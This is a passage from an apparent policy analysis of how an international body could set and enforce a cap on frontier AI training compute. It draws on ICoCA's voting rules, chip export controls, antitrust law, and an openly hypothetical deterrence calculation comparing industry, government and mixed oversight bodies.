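Companies, governments and civil society groups each hold four of the 12 seats on ICoCA's board. Under *The Articles of Association*, a board decision normally needs eight votes, with at least two from each group. Any three company directors can therefore block a decision that all the other directors support, and so can any three directors from either of the other groups. Changes to the code need a two-thirds majority of the voting members present in each group.

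Companies can also hold up decisions by staying away. The minutes in ICoCA's *Q1* (2026) show that too few company directors attended an April 2026 board meeting for the board to formally adopt resolutions, so it had to confirm its approvals by email. There is no sign that the directors were absent on purpose, and ICoCA's *Q2 2025 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) record enough directors from all three groups. But the same attendance rule could be dangerous in a body that had to decide within days whether to stop a training run.

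At the end of October 2024, ICoCA had 157 companies, 58 civil society groups and eight governments, according to its *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024). By April 2026 it had 189 companies and ten governments. Most companies don't seem to join for the vote. In 2024, 73 of the 157 were affiliates. Affiliates accept monitoring but can't vote, according to an ICoCA factsheet (2020).

Customers seem to matter more. ICoCA's staff told the board in April 2026 that growth came largely from clients requiring certification when they invite bids, especially in Iraq and Somalia. Every security company working on TotalEnergies' oil pipeline in East Africa has to belong to ICoCA. Some affiliates don't seek full certification because their customers don't ask for it.

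Member companies assess their own performance in writing, and ICoCA checks public information and visits some sites. To be certified, a company must also hold a certificate under an outside standard that the board recognises. If the board finds a breach, it sets a deadline for correcting it and must begin suspension proceedings if the company doesn't take reasonable steps. The board can suspend or expel a company but can't order it to compensate a victim. The *Civil Society Statement on the Articles of Association*, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, had argued that the code would be credible only with a complaints process that could ensure a remedy.

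There appears to be no public count of the companies ICoCA has suspended, and no independent study of whether its members' guards behave better than guards at similar non-member companies. The association says serious problems are rare when companies renew their certificates, because it has monitored them in the meantime. That may be right, but problems would also seem rare if the checks missed them. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also looked good by its own account, until researchers compared members' pollution with that of other companies.

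Sharing power may also have made ICoCA less ambitious. ICoCA's *Tenth Annual General Assembly* describes the association's plan for 2019 to 2023 as a compromise between different views on certification, monitoring and complaints, and calls its ambition "moderate". ICoCA doesn't limit how many guards a company may employ or contracts it may win. Its record is therefore evidence about whether companies will join a body and accept monitoring, but not about whether they will give up business.

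### Advice, committees, votes and vetoes

Companies may see a limit as legitimate even if they have no vote on it. In the Vietnamese experiment described earlier, inviting firms to comment on a rule raised compliance modestly, although most of them made no comment that could have changed it. A body that only asked companies for advice could get the same benefit and keep full control of the limit.

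Company engineers on a technical committee can tell the body which training logs exist, how long a check would take and where a company might hide work. They can also propose definitions that exclude their own projects. The body can reduce this risk by having its own staff write the final text and by publishing what each company asked for.

Giving companies a vote helps mainly by getting reluctant ones to join, since they can expect to block a rule that would ruin them. How much their votes weaken the limit depends on the voting rule. If companies held four of 12 seats and decisions needed a simple majority, the other eight directors could together outvote them. Under ICoCA's rule, companies can lose only if they are divided. Giving each company a veto would weaken the limit even more, because the company least willing to accept a limit would decide how strict it was.

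ICoCA's articles also call for rules on conflicts of interest, including when a director should stay out of a decision. A director from a frontier developer would have a conflict in almost any vote on a compute cap. If the body applied such a rule strictly, companies could still vote on budgets and inspection procedures but not on the cap itself.

### Who sets and revises the number

A compute limit can become outdated quickly. Ansari notes that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, or grown tenfold about every 20 months. The European threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP. A threshold that triggers closer checks may have to rise so that it doesn't cover ordinary models, while a ceiling meant to hold back a dangerous ability may, as noted earlier, have to fall.

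*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a panel of experts revise the ceiling regularly. It points out that the European Commission can already update its threshold without full parliamentary approval. Under the proposal, the body would also use a broad set of ability tests and adjust the ceiling when a model matched earlier results with less compute. A formula like this would leave less room for lobbying, but companies would still have reason to argue over the tests.

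The rule for what happens when members can't agree matters as much as who votes. If companies have enough votes to block a decision, they can prevent any reduction in a cap that stays the same until members change it. But if the cap halves each year unless members vote to keep it, companies need support from governments to prevent a reduction.

Companies that controlled the limit would probably comply with it more often, but mainly because it would demand less of them. Even then, they might not comply fully. Some American computer makers broke export rules in the 1990s while the government was loosening them.

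### Inspectors whom companies don't control

Inspectors who are independent of the companies they inspect have less reason to overlook a breach, and rival companies have more reason to believe them. But independent inspectors can still miss breaches if they check the wrong thing. Responsible Care's auditors checked management systems, whereas the scientists who caught the breach of the ozone treaty measured the gas itself.

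ICoCA's articles offer a useful way to protect inspectors. The executive director can start a field review unless the board decides otherwise. Because board decisions need votes from all three groups, company directors can't stop a visit on their own. The same voting rule does, however, let them block a finding that a company must correct something.

For AI, the main weakness may be the inspectors' tools. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most are also the least developed.

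Companies may demand something in return for giving independent inspectors access, and that concession could weaken a limit even though inspection itself doesn't. The nuclear industry made such a demand, and its governments won a cap on inspection days.

### National law

An international body usually can't fine a company or search its offices, so it needs national governments to do this. National law also binds companies that never agreed to the limit. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) distinguishes organisations that governments create by treaty from private associations whose members are not states. It argues that AI needs the first kind, with binding power to make rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions. ICoCA, which oversees a code of conduct for private security companies, is a private association under Swiss law. Governments that join it promise to promote the code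 in their contracting, but they can say in advance which responsibilities their laws prevent them from taking on.

Some national rules are easy to reverse. In October 2023 an American executive order required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold, but the next president revoked it in January 2025. A law passed by Congress would have been harder to undo, so a company deciding whether to start a two-year project would have taken it more seriously.

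Writing a limit into national law makes companies more likely to comply and doesn't necessarily weaken the limit. But governments may agree only to limits their own companies can easily meet, or agree to stricter ones and not enforce them.

### Losing markets or chips

A company may also comply because breaking the limit would cost it customers or supplies. The risk of losing trade helped keep the American chemical industry supportive of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and private security companies join the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) because membership helps them win contracts. AI developers depend on a steady supply of advanced chips, so the risk of losing that supply could give them a similar reason to comply.

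Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes making access to the best chips conditional on oversight. A government would let a company build up a large stock of them only if the company accepted oversight. Countries that make the chips would export them only to countries with an approved system of oversight. Only a few countries would have to cooperate, because many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies. A register to track the chips could begin with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

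Belfield argues that developers can't escape a cutoff of new chips by stockpiling, since chips fall behind within a few years or even months. But the cutoff would also take time to hurt, so a company that already had enough chips for a forbidden training run could finish it first. The threat would also be weaker against Chinese developers, which already face export controls. The body could instead offer them access to chips as a reward. Even that may not persuade the Chinese government, which in 2026 restricted purchases of some chips that the United States was willing to license.

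Belfield acknowledges that withholding chips would encourage smuggling, research into training with less compute, and efforts by excluded countries to make their own chips. All of these would make the cap easier to get around without formally loosening it.

A government can also reward compliance with legal protection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to oversee developers. Companies that met a body's standards would get protection from some lawsuits and lose it if they stopped complying. Governments could authorise several competing bodies to experiment with different rules, but companies would then have reason to choose the most lenient body unless the government set a common minimum.

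### Exemptions and expiry dates

Exemptions help most where a limit would hurt a few companies far more than others. Governments might never have agreed to ban methyl bromide if farmers who had no alternative couldn't apply for more time. Those exemptions were generous at first but shrank to almost nothing. An AI body could similarly let companies finish training runs they had already paid for, as long as the body published how much compute it exempted and reduced that amount each year.

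A permanent exemption for a type of work, such as the one for safety research in Amodei's proposed waiting period, is riskier because companies can relabel other projects to qualify for it.

An expiry date can make a limit easier to accept. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years from 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. But companies have less reason to protect an arrangement that is about to end. In the earlier example of deterrence, a company kept to a limit only if continued cooperation was worth more than $2.5 billion to it. If each remaining year of cooperation is worth $1 billion to the company, it will keep to a five-year limit at first but break it once less than two and a half years remain.

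The body could avoid this by deciding on renewal early, or by continuing the limit unless members voted to end it. A one-year cap, such as the stopgap Dean and Larsen have in mind, would have to rely mainly on penalties from the first day.

### Rivals outside the body

The value of cooperation also depends on who takes part. Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone because it feared competitors would continue. Belfield thinks an international regime could focus on the five to ten largest developers, since nobody else could afford a frontier training run. But with so few companies, one company outside the regime could undo the restraint of all the others.

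China would be the hardest country to bring in as a member. Belfield sees general rivalry with the United States, Chinese objections to export controls, and Western fears of spying as obstacles. He expects an agency of American allies to be more likely. Such an agency could safely slow its members' AI development only while they kept a comfortable lead over Chinese developers.

Published model weights create a different problem, because other companies can build on them without repeating the training. Suppose one developer publishes a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and another company trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The second company has used only a fifth of a 10^25 cap, but the resulting model took 1.1 × 10^25 in total, which exceeds the cap. The body would need to count the compute used to train the original model, and to apply its rules before a developer publishes weights,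 since nobody can recall them afterwards.

Wider coverage can also weaken the limit. For example, four of five equally sized companies might be willing to cut their research compute by 30 per cent, and the fifth by only 5 per cent. If all five must agree on the same cut, total compute falls by 5 per cent. If the four go ahead alone, it falls by 24 per cent, but the fifth company may build the most dangerous model.

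### What competition law forbids

Companies that agreed on a compute cap among themselves could be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts generally treat a simple agreement between rivals to limit output as illegal, without considering whether it had benefits. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that limit production, investment or "technical development", which comes close to describing a cap on AI research.

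A company could risk a larger fine by agreeing with its rivals to slow down than by breaking Europe's AI safety rules. European fines for such agreements can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, or $5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. The AI Act's highest fine for the same company, as a developer of general-purpose models, would be $1.5 billion.

A safety motive is not a reliable defence against antitrust claims. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected safety as a reason for suppressing competition. European law is more flexible. In 1999 the European Commission allowed manufacturers to agree to stop selling their least efficient washing machines, partly because customers would save on electricity. An AI cap would be harder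 to defend this way, since customers would get weaker models and the disaster it was meant to prevent might never have happened even without the cap.

The Commission has also punished companies for agreeing to hold back technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI cap would also involve rivals deciding together how good their technology should be, although it might make products safer, whereas the carmakers' agreement made theirs dirtier.

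Rivals that exchange plans for training runs might use the information to coordinate prices or product launches. That risk would be lower if each company reported to an independent auditor who published only broad totals.

The American antitrust waiver that Amodei requested wouldn't make anyone join or comply, and it wouldn't protect a company from European or Chinese authorities. To keep companies from using it to raise prices, lawmakers could limit the waiver to the compute cap, require a public official to approve each agreement, and have the waiver expire unless they renewed it.

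If a government sets the cap by law, there is no private agreement between companies to prosecute. Companies are generally allowed to lobby together for such a law, because American courts protect joint petitions to the government.

A body in which companies vote could fall between a private agreement and a government mandate. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled against a state board, run mostly by practising dentists, that had driven cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market. The board could not claim the state's immunity from competition law because the state did not actively supervise it. The case was about American states, not international organisations, but AI companies would still be better protected from competition claims if governments made the final decision on a cap and put it into national law.

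### Designs proposed for AI

Under most proposals for an international AI body, governments would make the rules and companies would mainly be subject to them. The table compares three of these proposals with the private bodies discussed earlier.

| Design | Who sets the rules | What part companies play | What a violator could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Governments | They obey national regulators | Trade with certified countries |
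| Agency modelled on the IAEA | Governments | They admit inspectors and share expertise in working groups | Access to new chips |
| Ceiling on training compute | Governments, with an expert panel | They need licences and use restricted chips | Chips and money |
| Authorised private bodies | Private bodies under government supervision | They choose a body and join it | Protection from some lawsuits |

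In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international organisation check whether each country's AI rules meet a common standard and certify the countries that pass. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them chips. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites existing bodies that monitor countries in a similar way, including the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering.

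Companies might prefer this design because they would deal with their own government and could keep foreign inspectors out. But the organisation might not catch a breach that the national regulator missed or ignored. The trade penalty would also fall on a whole country, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Governments would hesitate to use it against the United States or China, where most frontier developers are.

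Belfield's agency would check companies and data centres more directly. It would start by comparing companies' published promises with what independent testers found, then try remote monitoring, and only later send inspectors. To protect trade secrets, inspectors could examine a random selection of chips for tampering without seeing the work running on them. This would take time, as it did for the IAEA, whose model inspection agreement came more than a decade after its founding.

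Belfield also describes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models. Companies would be partners in the work instead of being inspected from outside, but they would give up much of their freedom to decide what to build.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global ceiling that would temporarily stop training above a set amount of compute. One method is to build the ceiling into chips, so that training runs stop automatically when they reach it. A company's willingness to comply would then matter less, provided the company couldn't tamper with the chips or obtain unrestricted ones. Until such chips are in use, the ceiling would depend on licences, export controls and audits.

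### Three bodies and one cap

We can compare an industry club, an inspectorate run only by governments and a mixed body using the 15 per cent cap on capabilities research from Dean and Larsen's proposal. The company in their example would have to cut capabilities research from 66 to 15 per cent of its compute, a drop of 51 percentage points. If each point were worth $40 million a year to the company, ignoring the cap completely would gain it $2.04 billion a year.

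All the other figures are invented too. The club's auditors, whom companies hire, have a 20 per cent chance of detecting a breach. Government inspectors have a 40 per cent chance. The mixed body's inspectors have a 50 per cent chance because company engineers help them recognise mislabelled work. The club can't impose a penalty. Under the other two bodies, a violator would pay a fine of $1.5 billion and lose chips worth $2 billion. Under all three, a violator would also lose cooperation worth $1.5 billion.

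| Body | Chance of detection | Penalty plus lost cooperation | Expected loss from a breach | Strictest cap it could maintain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry club | 20% | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion | about 59% |
| Government inspectorate | 40% | $5 billion | $2 billion | about 16% |
| Mixed body | 50% | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | about 4% |

The club could maintain only a cap that changed very little. Its members would have to value cooperation at more than $10.2 billion for the 15 per cent cap to hold. The government inspectorate falls just $40 million short of being able to enforce that cap, and a 41 per cent chance of detection would make up the difference. The mixed body could enforce the cap comfortably.

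But the mixed body might never adopt it, because under a voting rule like ICoCA's, three company directors could block any cap below 30 per cent. Companies would obey a 30 per cent cap, which would cut research compute by 36 percentage points. A government inspectorate's inspections would be weaker than the mixed body's, but they could just about sustain a 17 per cent cap, which would cut research compute by 49 points.

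False accusations would narrow the gap. If government inspectors wrongly punished 5 per cent of compliant companies, the inspectorate's deterrent would fall to $1.75 billion and its strictest cap would be about 22 per cent. Engineers who understand training jobs might prevent many of these mistakes.

A powerful outside rival would weaken all three bodies. If the rival's progress made cooperation worthless, the club would have no deterrent left. The government inspectorate could maintain a cap of about 31 per cent and the mixed body one of about 22 per cent, so neither could enforce the original 15 per cent.

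In this example, companies improve enforcement through their engineers but weaken the limit through their votes. A body could let engineers advise its inspectors but let only governments set the cap. If this kept the chance of detection at 50 per cent, the 15 per cent cap would hold, and the company would make the full cut of 51 points. Companies might refuse to send their engineers without a vote. National law would then have to require their help.
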